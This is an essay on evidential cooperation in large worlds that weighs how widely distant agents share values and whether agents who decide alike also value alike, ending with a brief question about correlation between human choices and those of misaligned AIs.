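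A consensus good can be worth an agent's while to fund without being morally good. If most agents had a slight taste for cruelty, then by the same calculation they would do best to spend their fortunes on it. Forethought has some hope that acausal cooperation would do better than agreements among humans, who might fund happy humans even if other kinds of minds could flourish more for the same resources. A good that appealed to many kinds of aliens would have to be less parochial. But the civilizations able to cooperate this way might mostly share a liking for survival, growth and knowledge, which are useful to almost any civilization but may have little value in themselves.

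## How could distant agents share an idiosyncratic value, and how many would?

Nobody else wants the outcome an egoist wants, but many agents can share other unusual values. However odd the value, an agent in another galaxy could want the same thing and produce some of it there. Such allies lower an agent's multiplier by an amount that depends on how many there are.

### Describing something without pointing to it

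Someone who wants "my culture" to flourish has a value that refers to its holder. If she instead wants a culture with certain rites, laws and music to exist, strangers can share her goal. Other values also come in these two versions.

| Refers to its holder | Describes its object | What satisfies only the description |
|---|---|---|
| My culture | A culture with these rites, laws and music | A culture in another galaxy that developed them independently |
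| My nation | A nation with this language and constitution | A matching nation whose citizens know nothing of Earth |
| Simulations of me | Simulations of anyone exactly like me | Simulations of a duplicate with no connection to me |

To find out which version someone holds, one could ask whether a perfect replica would please her just as much if it had no link to her. Someone who values only simulations "causally downstream" of herself, in Forethought's phrase, would say no, because she requires the simulation to come from a scan of her or something else she did. "Causally downstream of me" refers to the holder herself rather than adding to a description, because the chain of causes has to start with her.

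Names can also be hidden pointers to particular things. Someone who wants societies to live by the Bible is naming a particular book. If Lewis was right that thinking about a particular thing mostly requires a causal link to it, a distant agent can't care about that book, only about any book with the same text. Oesterheld expects extraterrestrials to care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States, though he thinks a few will care a lot. On Lewis's view, those few care about matching texts and countries.

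The reasons people give for a value often don't match what they actually value. Nationalists, for example, may praise their country for its freedom. Oesterheld observes that if they cared about such impartial reasons, their own country would often not rank first, and it would seldom lead by much. By contrast, someone who prefers Sweden to Iran because Sweden is more tolerant of gay people has a reason to favor any equally tolerant society, wherever it is.

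The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues divide morality into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Oesterheld argues that loyalty, authority and sanctity do little to support cooperation between distant agents because each group attaches them to different things. He quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who points out that American social conservatives respect the authorities of their own tribe, not authority in general, and are glad when Iranians protest against their government. Conservatives on two planets could therefore have very similar minds and still see no value in each other's efforts, and each might even dislike what the other's loyalty produces.

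A value of this kind can become shareable if its holder generalizes it. Someone may want children everywhere to obey their own parents, or every people to keep its own traditions. Such values don't single out the holder's own family or traditions, so anyone could hold them. Oesterheld suggests that some Christian conservatives would approve of parental authority even if the parents were Muslims or extraterrestrials. But he thinks the wish to preserve other people's traditions is usually weak. Few would defend human sacrifice as a tradition, and he believes most people in Western countries want bullfighting abolished.

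### From exact copies to any mind

A description with more details will usually appeal to fewer agents. Forethought places values on a spectrum that starts with copies of oneself, then moves to societies that share one's nationality, culture or ideology, and then to societies of human-like minds. The spectrum continues with the experiences that a widely shared ethical system ranks highest and ends with whatever an objectively true ethical system ranks highest, if there is one. Agents can gain by shifting resources from any point on the spectrum to a more widely shared one, so they don't need to find a good that everyone values.

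We can only guess where most values belong on the spectrum. Oesterheld guesses that far more agents across the multiverse admire eternal flames than follow a typical religion or tribe, but that fewer admire them than value justice, welfare or freedom. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, an online discussion of how much of human morality would matter to other minds, one participant rated how likely an evolved alien species is to have three traits. The participant gave pleasure and pain a high probability, because learning by reward can easily evolve, a human-like dislike of monotony a medium probability, and a sense of humor a low one. If these ratings are right, a galaxy without pain would appeal to far more kinds of agents than a galaxy full of comedy.

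An agent can do better by funding a less widely shared good if she values it more. Forethought describes a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to simulations of herself, 0.01 if it benefits her nation, and 0.0001 if it goes to consensium. Of 10 billion people, a billion are nationalists for the same nation. If she coordinates with her fellow nationalists to fund their nation, each unit she gives up brings her 1,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 10 million. If she coordinates with everyone to fund consensium, it brings her 10,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1 million. Both are far better than the 1 she would get from simulations of herself, but she prefers to fund her nation.

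In general, let *S* be the size of the smaller group and *v<sub>S</sub>* the value she places on its good, and let *L* and *v<sub>L</sub>* be the same for the larger group. She should choose the smaller group if

*S* × *v<sub>S</sub>* > *L* × *v<sub>L</sub>*

She must prefer the narrow good by a factor greater than the ratio of the larger group's size to the smaller's. The nationalist values national benefit 100 times as much as consensium, and the larger group is only 10 times the size, so she meets this condition. With fewer than 100 million fellow nationalists, she would do better to choose consensium.

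Whole nations can also be in the position of the selfish galaxy owners. Suppose there are ten such nations and everyone values consensium at 0.002. If all 10 billion people fund it, each unit brings a contributor 20 million, twice the 10 million she gets from national coordination. But if only her own nation switches, each unit brings her just 2 million. The nations then need an enforceable agreement or correlated decisions, as the galaxy owners did.

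An agent's correlation with distant agents matters as well as their number. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* (2023) takes an agent's influence on a goal to be proportional to the number of agents who share it, weighted by their power and multiplied by her average correlation with them. Each side of the rule therefore needs correlation as a third factor. If agents correlate more with those who share their values, as DiGiovanni suspects, small groups have more influence than their size suggests.

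Oesterheld points out that an idiosyncratic value is often no more common than its opposite. Many people like Marxism, Islam or the United States, and many others dislike them. If a Marxist's decision to spend on her cause is evidence that equally numerous anti-Marxists spend on theirs, the two efforts may cancel out, much as the evil twin gave his winnings to a cause that undid the work of the other player's charity.

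A large coalition is also harder to serve if its members want different things. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* expects cooperators to form clusters around shared priorities. Four value systems might support one project and four others another, with some overlap. Each value system that joins a compromise leaves less attention for the others, and it takes longer to work out how best to help three hundred value systems than three. Consensium largely avoids this problem because all its supporters want the same thing. Some values are also easier for strangers to think of. CLR presumes that many agents know simple views such as utilitarianism, while only a few know any given parochial one.

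### How rare is a detailed value?

If a value consists of independent yes-or-no details, and agents across the universe are evenly split on each, then each detail halves the share of agents who hold the value, so 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> of agents hold a value with *k* details.

| Number of details | Share of agents who match on all of them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | About 1 in a million |
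| 40 | About 1 in a trillion |
| 100 | About 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> |

If correlations are equal, an agent should fund a 20-detail good instead of a universally valued one only if she values it more than a million times as much. She can also fund a good with fewer details. Dropping a detail doubles the number of supporters, so a detail is worth keeping only if it more than doubles the good's value to her. Forethought's nationalist values national benefit 100 times as much as consensium, which would justify at most six yes-or-no details (2<sup>6</sup> = 64 and 2<sup>7</sup> = 128), far too few to describe a nation's language.

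Real values don't divide agents this neatly. If nine in ten agents dislike pain, adding "without pain" to a description hardly reduces its appeal, while a requirement to honor a particular prophet might exclude almost everyone. Details can also be correlated. If most agents who value music also value dance, requiring both is little more restrictive than requiring music alone. Twenty details could therefore leave far more or far fewer than one agent in a million.

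Human values provide a little evidence about what exists elsewhere. Finnveden notes that when some humans hold a value, we know that evolved species sometimes come to hold it, and that minds very like ours can. So the share is above zero for any value found on Earth. But we can't learn much from one planet's history about how far above zero it is.

Exact copies are by far the rarest allies. As Forethought points out, the number of possible human genomes is astronomical, and even people with the same genome may diverge because they lead different lives. In *Parallel Universes*, Tegmark (2003) nevertheless argued that everyone has exact copies if space is infinite and matter fills it fairly evenly, as the most popular cosmological model implied. Tegmark's crude estimate puts your nearest copy about 10 to the power of 10<sup>29</sup> meters away, which is a 1 followed by 10<sup>29</sup> zeros.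 The most distant objects we can see are only about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> meters away, a number with 27 digits.

Tegmark explains the method for a larger case, a copy of the whole observable universe. At temperatures up to 10<sup>8</sup> kelvin, a region of that size has room for about 10<sup>115</sup> protons. Each place can be full or empty, so there are 2 to the power of 10<sup>115</sup> possible arrangements. If arrangements occur at random, one would have to search roughly that many regions to find a match. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the distance to the match is about the cube root of the number of regions. That is roughly 10 to the power of 10<sup>115</sup> meters, because taking the cube root of such a large number barely changes how it is written.

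The nearest copy of a person is probably much closer than the estimate suggests, because planet formation and evolution make creatures like us more likely than they would be if particles were scattered at random. Tegmark notes that these processes are at work everywhere. The observable universe alone probably has at least 10<sup>20</sup> habitable planets.

A copy who matches you today may not match you tomorrow. To guarantee that your copy's perceptions will match yours for the next century, everything within 100 light-years of you would have to be copied too. Tegmark estimates that the nearest such region is about 10 to the power of 10<sup>91</sup> meters away. An agent who cares about anyone who matches her at this moment therefore has far more allies than one who cares only about people whose lives will match hers for another hundred years.

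In the earlier example, an agent who values simulations of anyone exactly like her had a thousand copies among a billion other agents. If copies are even roughly as rare as Tegmark's estimate suggests, a billion agents picked at random would almost certainly include none. Exact copies would then noticeably lower her multiplier only if she had almost no correlation with anyone else. Many more agents would share a less exact value, such as wanting people with her main traits to exist, so it could lower her multiplier much more.

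### Counting in an infinite universe

If space is infinite in the way Tegmark describes, there are infinitely many exact copies of you and infinitely many agents who place some value on happy lives. *S* and *L* are then both infinite, and dividing one by the other gives no answer. Pairing the members of the two groups doesn't help either. You can pair every whole number with a multiple of a million (1 with 1,000,000, 2 with 2,000,000 and so on), so in that sense there are as many multiples of a million as whole numbers.

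Densities give a more useful answer. Among the whole numbers up to any large limit, about one in a million is a multiple of a million. We can treat agents the same way by counting the holders of each value inside a sphere around the Earth and finding the ratio that the two counts approach as the sphere grows. In the illustrative count, one agent in a million in every large sphere holds a given 20-detail value. The rule for choosing between groups still works if *S* and *L* stand for densities instead of totals. Exact copies also have a tiny but nonzero density.

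This method works best if large regions of space resemble one another. According to Tegmark, variations in the amount of matter shrink to about one part in 100,000 at the scale of the observable universe. Under the inflation theory he favors, sampling many regions of one infinite space gives the same frequencies as sampling many universes with random starting conditions. The share of agents with a given value is then the probability that a randomly chosen agent holds it.

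The method is less reliable if new universes keep forming, because the answer can depend on the order of counting. Suppose we list the whole numbers with two odd numbers for every even one: 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on. Every number appears eventually, but far into the list about two thirds of the numbers so far are odd, instead of half. Within a single space, counting outward by distance is a natural choice. Separate universes have no such order, so we need a rule for how much weight each gets. Tegmark called this the measure problem and considered it unsolved for some multiverse theories. CLR adds that, because there may be infinitely many agents, a decision might influence a "lower measure" of them, not just a smaller number. If new universes keep forming, a value could be held by one in a million agents under one measure and be far more common under another.

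### What a near miss is worth

Counting only exact matches assumes that a good with one wrong detail is worthless. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) comes close to claiming this about human values. It argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals shaping it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. Its example of a mind that lacks only our dislike of boredom illustrates how much a single omission might matter.

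Suppose a randomly chosen agent produces her own version of the good in the 20-detail example, with each detail right half the time. If a single wrong detail makes the good worthless to you, her version has about a one-in-a-million chance of being worth anything. If each wrong detail instead removes a tenth of the remaining value, then each detail preserves 95% of the value on average, and the expected value of her version is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, of your ideal. If you are this tolerant, you are close to valuing a consensus good, because most of what other agents make is worth something to you.

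Oesterheld agrees that human values are fragile, but less so than Yudkowsky claims. Two futures that each miss important parts of human values could still differ enormously in worth. A universe of endlessly repeated happiness might be boring, but it would be much better than a universe full of suffering. He admits that this judgment may reflect his own values, which strongly prioritize preventing suffering. He also points out that Yudkowsky was thinking of artificial intelligence, where the main difficulty is getting a machine to care about human values at all. A cooperator, by contrast, already wants to help and only lacks information about how.

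Oesterheld then draws two imaginary maps on which each point is a possible value system. On the first, the value systems that agents hold form small, scattered clusters with empty space between them. If those values are also fragile, a cooperator who aims at one cluster and narrowly misses produces something that nobody wants. On the second, the values that agents hold fill one compact region, more densely in some parts than in others, so a near miss benefits someone with slightly different values. He warns that he had no factual basis for where he placed the clusters on the first map.

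Oesterheld thinks moral views on Earth form clusters, shaped by religions, nations and political camps. Many people hold most of the moral views of the Bible or most of those of the Quran, but far fewer hold an even mixture. Yet he regards these packages as partly accidents of history. Elsewhere, the Bible may make it a duty to fast during Ramadan. In a large enough multiverse, all such variations exist, and Oesterheld believes they are probably at least as common as the two clusters on Earth. Their existence does little to support his compact map, however, because almost every possible value has some holders in an infinite universe. The map depends on how densely those holders fill the gaps between clusters. If some packages hold together better than others wherever they arise, the gaps could remain nearly empty.

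Oesterheld also draws on psychology to explain why he expects values about distant places to be less fragile. People tend to think about distant things in terms of their central features and about nearby things in detail. Someone may care exactly how her own town celebrates a holiday but want only kindness and happiness for a town in another galaxy. Her wishes for that galaxy would be easy to satisfy because they contain few details. Oesterheld treats the evidence as tentative, partly because hardly anyone has studied how people care about alien civilizations.

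In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, participants disagreed about how similar evolution makes values. One argued that natural selection can't work on indestructible beings, so all evolved creatures must have come to value protecting themselves, and our seemingly provincial values may be common on many planets. Another replied that some of an alien's values could be recognizable even if its value system as a whole was not, and expected carnivores or non-social creatures to have quite different values from ours. Both could be right if broad values recur often but detailed combinations of them are rare.

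This difference could matter for people who think a future must get many specifically human things right to be good, but that suffering is enough to make it bad. Finnveden infers that many more aliens might share such a person's concern about suffering than her vision of a good future. If ten times as many agents shared the concern as shared the vision, but they correlated with her half as much on average, working to reduce suffering would give her five times as much influence. She might then do better by funding relief from suffering than by funding her ideal society.

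### When one good can serve different values

Agents with different values may still be able to help one another, depending on what they want and what they can make. The queen who wanted paperclips and the king who wanted staples had nothing to trade, because a ton of steel could satisfy only one of them. The same would be true of a thousand rulers who each wanted a different item of stationery.

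Oesterheld also considers monarchs who become more efficient as they produce more. Suppose that output is the square of the steel used, so that 100 tons yields 10,000 units. If both monarchs split their steel evenly between the two products, the total for each product is 50<sup>2</sup> + 50<sup>2</sup> = 5,000 units, instead of the 10,000 they would get if each made only their own, so cooperation would harm them both. If output is instead the square root of the steel used, making only one's own product yields 10 units, while splitting yields about 7.1 units of each product in each universe, or 14.1 in total across the two universes. Both monarchs can then gain from trade even though no object is both a paperclip and a staple.

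They can also trade if each is better at serving the other's values than its own. Suppose the queen's steel makes twice as many staples as paperclips, and the king's makes twice as many paperclips as staples. Each can then give the other two units by giving up one, so by the transfer condition both should switch if their correlation is above 0.5. But each could easily be better at serving its own values, since the queen probably knows more about paperclips and may not know exactly which staples the king likes. Oesterheld doubts that distant agents usually have a strong advantage at pursuing their own goals, though, because money and political influence are useful for almost any goal.

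The same thing can sometimes satisfy both parties, as when a society's citizens are both happy and virtuous. Forethought gives the example of someone who cares about pleasure and someone who cares about freedom, each of whom controls a galaxy. Each can add what the other values to their own society while giving up little of what they value themselves. Suppose each values their own ideal society at 1, a mixed society at 0.8 and the other's ideal society at 0. If both create mixed societies, each gets 1.6 instead of 1. By switching to a mixed society, each loses 0.2 at home and gives the other 0.8, so switching is worthwhile if the correlation between their choices is above 0.25.

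With perfect correlation and equal resources, a mixed good benefits all *n* value systems if it gives each more than 1/*n* of the value that the same resources would produce if spent on that system's ideal good. A monarch who divides steel equally among *n* products gives each value system exactly 1/*n*, so nobody gains. For a good that combines pleasure and freedom, the fraction may be well above one half, but it will tend to fall as the mixture has to satisfy more value systems.

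Some agents can gain little even from those who share their values exactly. Oesterheld imagines civilizations of brilliant mathematicians who care mainly about new and interesting mathematical knowledge. Once any of them knows a result, finding it again elsewhere adds nothing. A stranger who wanted to help wouldn't know which results the mathematicians already had, and the mathematicians would probably discover most of the stranger's results themselves. In an infinite universe, every result may already be known somewhere, leaving nothing new to contribute.

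## Are agents who decide alike also likely to value alike?

A value that one agent in a million holds may be far more common among agents who make decisions the way its holder does. The multiplier includes only correlated agents, so its size depends on whether agents who decide alike also tend to have similar values. In Forethought's essay on moral public goods, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor all accept that the space of possible idiosyncratic values is vast, and that some agents will share your decision procedure but not your idiosyncratic values. They disagree about how strongly decision procedures and values are correlated in practice, and therefore about how large the multiplier is, but they don't say who holds which view.

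Suppose one agent in a million wants a culture with certain rites to exist, and everyone values consensium slightly. If the choice of one such agent is equally good evidence about all agents, whatever they value, then those who share her wish account for a millionth of the total correlation, and her multiplier is about a million. If they account for half of it, her multiplier is 2, and she should fund consensium only if she values it more than half as much as her culture.

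The disagreement matters less for someone whose idiosyncratic value is her own consumption. Even if she correlates only with agents whose values have the same form as hers, the denominator of her multiplier stays at 1. She only needs enough correlated agents who share her slight concern for consensium.

### Why the link might be loose

Oesterheld argues that how agents decide is only loosely linked to what they value, because decision theories are about how to pursue goals, not which goals to have. Under EDT, the agent's own values determine which news is best, so the twenty sadists in his donation game have the same reason to reply C as twenty people who want money. The calculation would also be the same if ten players were sadists and ten cared only about dollars, as long as the organizer gave each player the reward she wanted.

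One could combine the correct decision theory and the correct morality into a different kind of theory. Oesterheld grants that some people might consider this theory objectively correct. But a pure sadist would have no reason to adopt it, because she would achieve more of what she wants with an ordinary decision theory. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom have defended a similar claim about intelligence, called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

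Oesterheld gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the essayist Brian Tomasik, who both think decision theory should consider more than causal effects but have significantly different values. This shows that accepting such a theory doesn't commit people to one set of values. EDT leaves open what an agent values and how she assigns conditional probabilities, which Oesterheld takes as a sign that very different minds can use it. But this openness also means that people who use the same theory can choose differently, so the example is weaker evidence about whether agents who decide alike have similar values.

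He concedes that decision procedures and values may correlate in practice even if they are independent in principle, and he expects they could do so in various ways. But he thinks it very unlikely that the link is strong enough to make acausal cooperation much less important. Someone who expects a tight link can still agree that EDT could serve any goal, so the dispute is mostly about how strong the link is in practice.

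Your choice to cooperate could even be evidence that agents with other values don't, if they tended to do the opposite of what you do. Oesterheld doubts this. Suppose you think that 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered acausal cooperation practice it, and you learn that one of them, picked at random, does. You would probably raise your estimate a little, not lower it. Evolution is unlikely to have produced agents who reason as you do and then do the opposite.

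He adds a mathematical limit. Write 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and measure how far two agents' choices move together by their covariance. Because the variance of the total number of cooperators can't be negative, the average covariance between pairs in a group of *n* agents can't be lower than

−1 / (4(*n* − 1))

For a billion agents this limit is about −2.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, while the average can be as high as 1/4. But the limit still allows strong opposition between groups. For example, there could be two equal camps with different values, in which allies always choose alike and opponents always choose differently. The positive covariances within the camps would then nearly cancel the negative ones between them, and the average would be exactly at the limit. So the point about evolution is a stronger reason than the mathematics to rule out this kind of link between values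 and choices.

### Would good reasoners agree about morality?

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts as real as the facts of science. Some also believe that any rational agent who investigates these facts will come to accept them. If being rational includes using the right decision theory, everyone who uses it might end up with the same values. They would have nothing to trade, although some values would still require them to coordinate.

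Oesterheld replies that cooperators don't need to have found the correct decision theory. Evidential, timeless and updateless decision theory all support this kind of cooperation, so an agent can take part without being the realist's ideal reasoner. He also sees no sign that people who reject CDT are converging on the same values. But their present disagreement is only weak evidence about where much longer reflection would lead.

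Unlike full convergence, partial convergence would raise the multiplier. Suppose careful reasoners all came to care somewhat about the flourishing of any being but kept their different personal attachments. Each would then have more partners who shared her consensus value, but no more who shared her idiosyncratic one. Forethought expects the gains from coordination to be largest in such a case. A link between decision procedures and values therefore lowers the multiplier only if it extends to idiosyncratic values.

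### Common origins

Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* challenges the loose link more directly. He wrote it in 2023 and later published it with a warning that it might not reflect his current views. Buhler accepts that people should, in theory, engage in ECL. But he doubts that ECL should change what any human does, because he thinks the agents whose decisions correlate with a person's either roughly share her values or have values she can hardly predict.

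He gives three conditions for two agents' decisions to correlate:

1. Their decision theories are compatible.
2. They process information similarly enough to form the same beliefs, given the same evidence, about whether their decisions correlate.
3. They have received compatible evidence.

He thinks Oesterheld often writes as if the first condition were enough. His argument for a tight link between deciding alike and valuing alike has two premises. When two agents meet all the conditions, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or mental architecture. A common origin also strongly influences what agents value. So if Alice learns that her decision correlates with Alix's, she has strong evidence that Alix's values are not a random draw from those of all cooperators.

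To support the first premise, Buhler asks whether Alice after lunch is more likely to correlate with Alice before lunch or with a random cooperator from elsewhere in the multiverse who shares no origin with her. Almost anyone would pick Alice before lunch. He compares this to animal species, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike probably share ancestors, although unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features.

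This comparison is between one near-copy and one stranger, but the multiplier depends on totals across all agents. Suppose Alice's correlation with her earlier self is 0.9, and her correlation with each of a trillion strangers is one in a billion. The strangers then count for 1,000 in total, over a thousand times as much as her earlier self. To establish a tight link, Buhler would need to show that the agents who share her values together outweigh those who don't. He acknowledges in a note that the gains from trade could be fairly large even if only a tiny fraction of her counterparts had different values, because the number of counterparts may be enormous. He suspects there are counterarguments he hasn't considered.

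Buhler also argues that correlation is fragile. Whether Alice accepts an argument may depend on her mood or on who tells her about it, so a slightly different version of her might decide independently. But so might strangers who share her values. If moods weaken her correlation with everyone equally, the numerator and denominator of her multiplier both shrink, and the ratio changes little as long as the totals stay large.

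His essay also treats correlation as all or nothing, for simplicity. If correlation comes in degrees, a mood can weaken it without eliminating it. Suppose Alice and Alix each follow the same line of reasoning half the time and a passing mood the other half, with the moods independent and both choices equally likely at the outset. Their correlation is ½ × ½ = 0.25, which would be plenty for cooperation in a large universe.

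Buhler also doubts that Alice can predict her counterparts' values, and this doubt is harder to answer. Even if she has counterparts who want different things, only certain life histories would have led them to decide as she does, so she can't assume that their values are typical of cooperators in general. Working out what they want might require simulations so accurate that they would use more resources than she could gain. He concludes that she should pursue her own values unless someone finds strong evidence about theirs. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to serve strangers' peculiar tastes, but less so for someone deciding whether to fund consensium, because she already knows what it is and only has to judge how many of her counterparts care about it too.

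### Only near-copies?

In an extreme version of the tight link, a person's decisions correlate only with those of her very close copies. Oesterheld notes that these copies would share most of her values, so she would have little reason to trade with them. He doubts this view because so many different minds can use the same decision theory. But he considers the question open, since there is no agreed theory of how an agent should reason about a world that contains itself and others like it.

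Near-copies are better partners for an egoist. Two near-copies who each want to eat well themselves want different outcomes, as Ann and Bo do. If both also care slightly about consensium, they can gain from each other's contributions to it. On the near-copy view, an agent with mostly indexical values would have fewer partners than Oesterheld expects, but might still have a great many in a very large universe.

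### What exactly is the agent deciding?

Correlation is a property of particular decisions. Two people might choose alike when they split a restaurant bill but independently when they vote. So the strength of the link between deciding alike and valuing alike may depend on the decision.

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden measures our influence over a distant civilization by the probability that it takes its own analogous action if we take ours, with its behavior otherwise independent of ours. If it has no analogous action, our influence is zero. Someone who restores a polluted river to please distant nature lovers has no obvious counterpart on a planet without rivers. But if she thinks of herself as helping agents with other values while giving up little by her own, she may have counterparts on any inhabited planet.

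*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, the 2024 companion to Chi and Aldred's essay, relies on a description of the second kind. It acknowledges that distant agents have very different options, that they may disagree even about what counts as doing nothing, and that they may fall into several clusters of decision procedures, with no influence between clusters. But all of them could consider the same abstract commitment, which is to do their best from now on for the combined values of the agents they cooperate with. If such a commitment is possible, occurs naturally to many agents, and is one they all face in a similar way, then their differing options don't matter.

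Finnveden makes a related argument in *Asymmetric ECL*. An agent can adopt a general procedure of departing from her usual behavior only when she can expect this to further her own values. The case for adopting it doesn't depend on her particular situation, so her decision to adopt it is plausibly analogous to the decisions of agents who live very differently and have different values.

DiGiovanni objected to the abstract commitment in a comment on the companion piece. He called the claim about commitments a crux for how relevant ECL is to us, and said that it made him somewhat more favorable to ECL overall, but he was not convinced. His argument runs as follows:

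1. Intending now to help a broad range of values is different from making one's future self do so.
2. Later, that future self faces a concrete act that is much better for a broad range of values than for his own.
3. He can do it, but he knows that he isn't simply maximizing everyone's combined values. His doing it therefore tells him nothing about whether his earlier self made a real commitment, or whether others did.
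4. His choice is evidence only about agents who make decisions as he does in that concrete situation.

The third step resembles the case of someone who refuses gum because of a medical study and so learns little about her genes from refusing it. The later self also knows why he is acting, and this knowledge "screens off" the evidence his act might otherwise have given him about commitments elsewhere.

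People can try to influence their later selves in cruder ways, such as spending time in communities with other values. DiGiovanni would be wary of irreversibly changing his values on the basis of such a complex argument. He adds that the more specific such a measure is, the fewer agents face a similar choice. He also calls the matter philosophically confusing and says he isn't confident in his answer.

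The argument doesn't apply to an agent who can bind its later self, since its later acts would follow from the commitment. Most humans can't do this reliably, so they have to decide case by case. That alone doesn't show that their counterparts share their values. But someone who judges a concrete act by its effects on suffering or art decides partly on the basis of her values, and a person with other values would judge the same act differently.

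In a 2025 essay, DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making on which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He concludes that ECL may give no practical guidance to humans or early AI systems, and probably gives none to advanced superintelligences either. If he is right, the person who wants a culture with certain rites should expect her multiplier to be closer to 2 than to a million.

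### What a choice reveals to someone who knows her own values

An agent usually knows what she values before she decides. Her reasons for choosing determine whether her choice is evidence only about the behavior of people who share her values. Oesterheld's rule is that if you act only because of some reason, your act gives you no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. If Anna bandages her wounded right arm to stop the bleeding, she learns that other people will probably bandage their own wounds, but not that people like to put bandages on right arms.

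The same rule applies to cooperation. Someone who replies C in the donation game because the correlation argument convinced her learns nothing about nineteen players who think the argument is ridiculous, but she does learn about anyone it might convince, whatever they want. If she instead replies C because she loves art and expects the others to spend the money on it, she learns mainly about art lovers.

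A small model with invented numbers illustrates the dispute. Suppose you don't yet know whether people who think like you will find the argument convincing. You think it equally likely that 90% of them will cooperate and that 10% will. If you cooperate, the first possibility becomes 90% likely, and you should expect 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them to cooperate. If you defect, you should expect 18%. Your correlation with each of them is therefore 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

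Now let *h* be the probability that people with other values respond to the argument just as people with your values do. Otherwise, their response is independent of yours. Your correlation with them is

0.64 × *h*

If *h* is 1, values make no difference to whom you correlate with, and if *h* is 0, you correlate only with people who share your values. You know your own values whatever *h* is, so knowing them doesn't by itself remove the evidence your choice gives you about others. You would lose that evidence if you knew that your values had determined your choice. If you already knew how you would respond to the argument, your choice would give you no new evidence about anyone, including people who share your values.

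Finnveden gives arguments on both sides about the size of *h*. The case for cooperating is much the same whatever one values, so one agent's decision to act on it should be about equally good evidence of what any other agent will decide. On the other hand, people learn how often others act on such arguments mostly by watching what others do. Their own choices may therefore be evidence mainly about agents who are especially similar to them and in especially similar situations, and shared values may be an important part of that similarity. He points out that this objection matters only if the group of similar agents is fairly broad, because a choice is the strongest evidence about each exact counterpart, but weaker evidence about far more agents adds up to more.

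He was quite uncertain, but judged that his decisions were at least 10% as much evidence about people with other values as about people who shared his. By his reasoning, he should then care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own. The figure summarizes his uncertainty and is not a measurement. He gives one reason for confidence in the case of people concerned with the far future. Some of them mainly want to bring about good things and others mainly want to prevent bad ones, but members of both groups have thought about ECL in similar ways.

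He also describes two factions that compete for influence. Each person can spend money on the struggle or on a project that both factions value. Suppose that a dollar spent on the struggle moves one unit of influence from one faction to the other, while a dollar spent on the common project is worth *g* units to each. If you move your dollar to the project, your allies elsewhere become more likely to do so, which costs your faction some influence. Your opponents elsewhere also become more likely to do so, which gives it some back. Let *r* be the total correlation with opponents divided by the total with allies, counting yourself among the allies. Moving the dollar is worthwhile if

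*g* > (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

| Evidence about opponents, relative to allies (*r*) | What the common project must be worth (*g*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | Anything above 0 |
| 0.5 | More than 0.33 |
| 0.1 | More than 0.82 |
| 0 | More than 1 |

At Finnveden's lower bound of 10%, acausal reasoning makes only a modest difference to the struggle between equally large factions. The difference would be large if agents' values hardly affected how strongly their decisions correlate.

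### Are correlations facts?

The disagreement about *h* is harder to settle because correlations in EDT are the agent's own conditional probabilities, not facts that an observer could measure. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who stresses that EDT relies on these credences rather than on statistical frequencies. In a discussion under the piece, a co-author remarks that you could in principle even practice ECL with a rock, if you thought the rock more likely to fall given that you took a certain action, but that this would usually be a strange thing to believe.

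Two agents can therefore disagree about how strongly they correlate. Suppose each can give up 1 unit so that the other gains 10, which is worthwhile at any correlation above 0.1. Without either of them miscalculating, Alice might put the correlation at 0.3 and Bob at 0.05. Under EDT, Alice should then give and Bob should keep. But if Alice learns what Bob believes, she can predict that he will keep his unit, and her own choice is no longer evidence about his.

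Another commenter describes a similar difficulty. If you closely resemble someone but you are reasoning about ECL and she isn't, that difference may destroy the correlation your reasoning relies on. A correlation is useful only if it still holds once you take it into account, so the agents who matter are probably those who go through the same reasoning.

Oesterheld compares the problem to one in Kant's ethics. Kant asked people to act only on rules that they could want everyone to follow, but it is hard to say which rule lies behind a given act. Someone who helps a stranger might be following the rule "help people in need", "help when it is easy" or "do what EDT recommends", and each rule would link her to a different set of agents. Oesterheld suspects that Kant's problem may have no single correct answer, but he thinks it makes more sense to say that there is a correct answer about correlations.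 That answer would follow from a correct account of how to learn about the world and how to decide. He adds that such accounts probably depend on prior probabilities. If so, two careful people could start from different priors and disagree about the multiplier without either making an error.

Buhler assumes that there is a fact about whether two agents' decisions correlate. He acknowledges that this is controversial, but expects his conclusions to be the same if there is no such fact. Even if correlation is subjective, an agent can't make cooperation benefit her by persuading herself that the correlation is high. If strangers with other values in fact decide independently of her, she will give up resources and get nothing in return, and she will never find out because she will never observe them.

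### Human and AI choices

Choices by humans and by distant AI systems are a useful test case, because these agents could differ in their minds, circumstances and values. Finnveden asks whether our decisions are evidence about those of misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose values are very different from what the species that first created them intended. He thinks our decisions are less likely to be evidence about what these AIs decide than about what evolved aliens decide. An AI's mind probably differs more from ours than an alien's does, and the decisions it faces probably do too.

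Neither of these reasons depends on the AI's values, since an AI that shared its makers' values would also have an unfamiliar mind and face unfamiliar decisions. To isolate the effect of values, we would have to compare two AIs of the same design, one with values like ours and one without. If decisions and values are tightly linked, our choices should be better evidence about what the first AI will choose than about what the second will, whereas a loose link should make them about equally good evidence about both.

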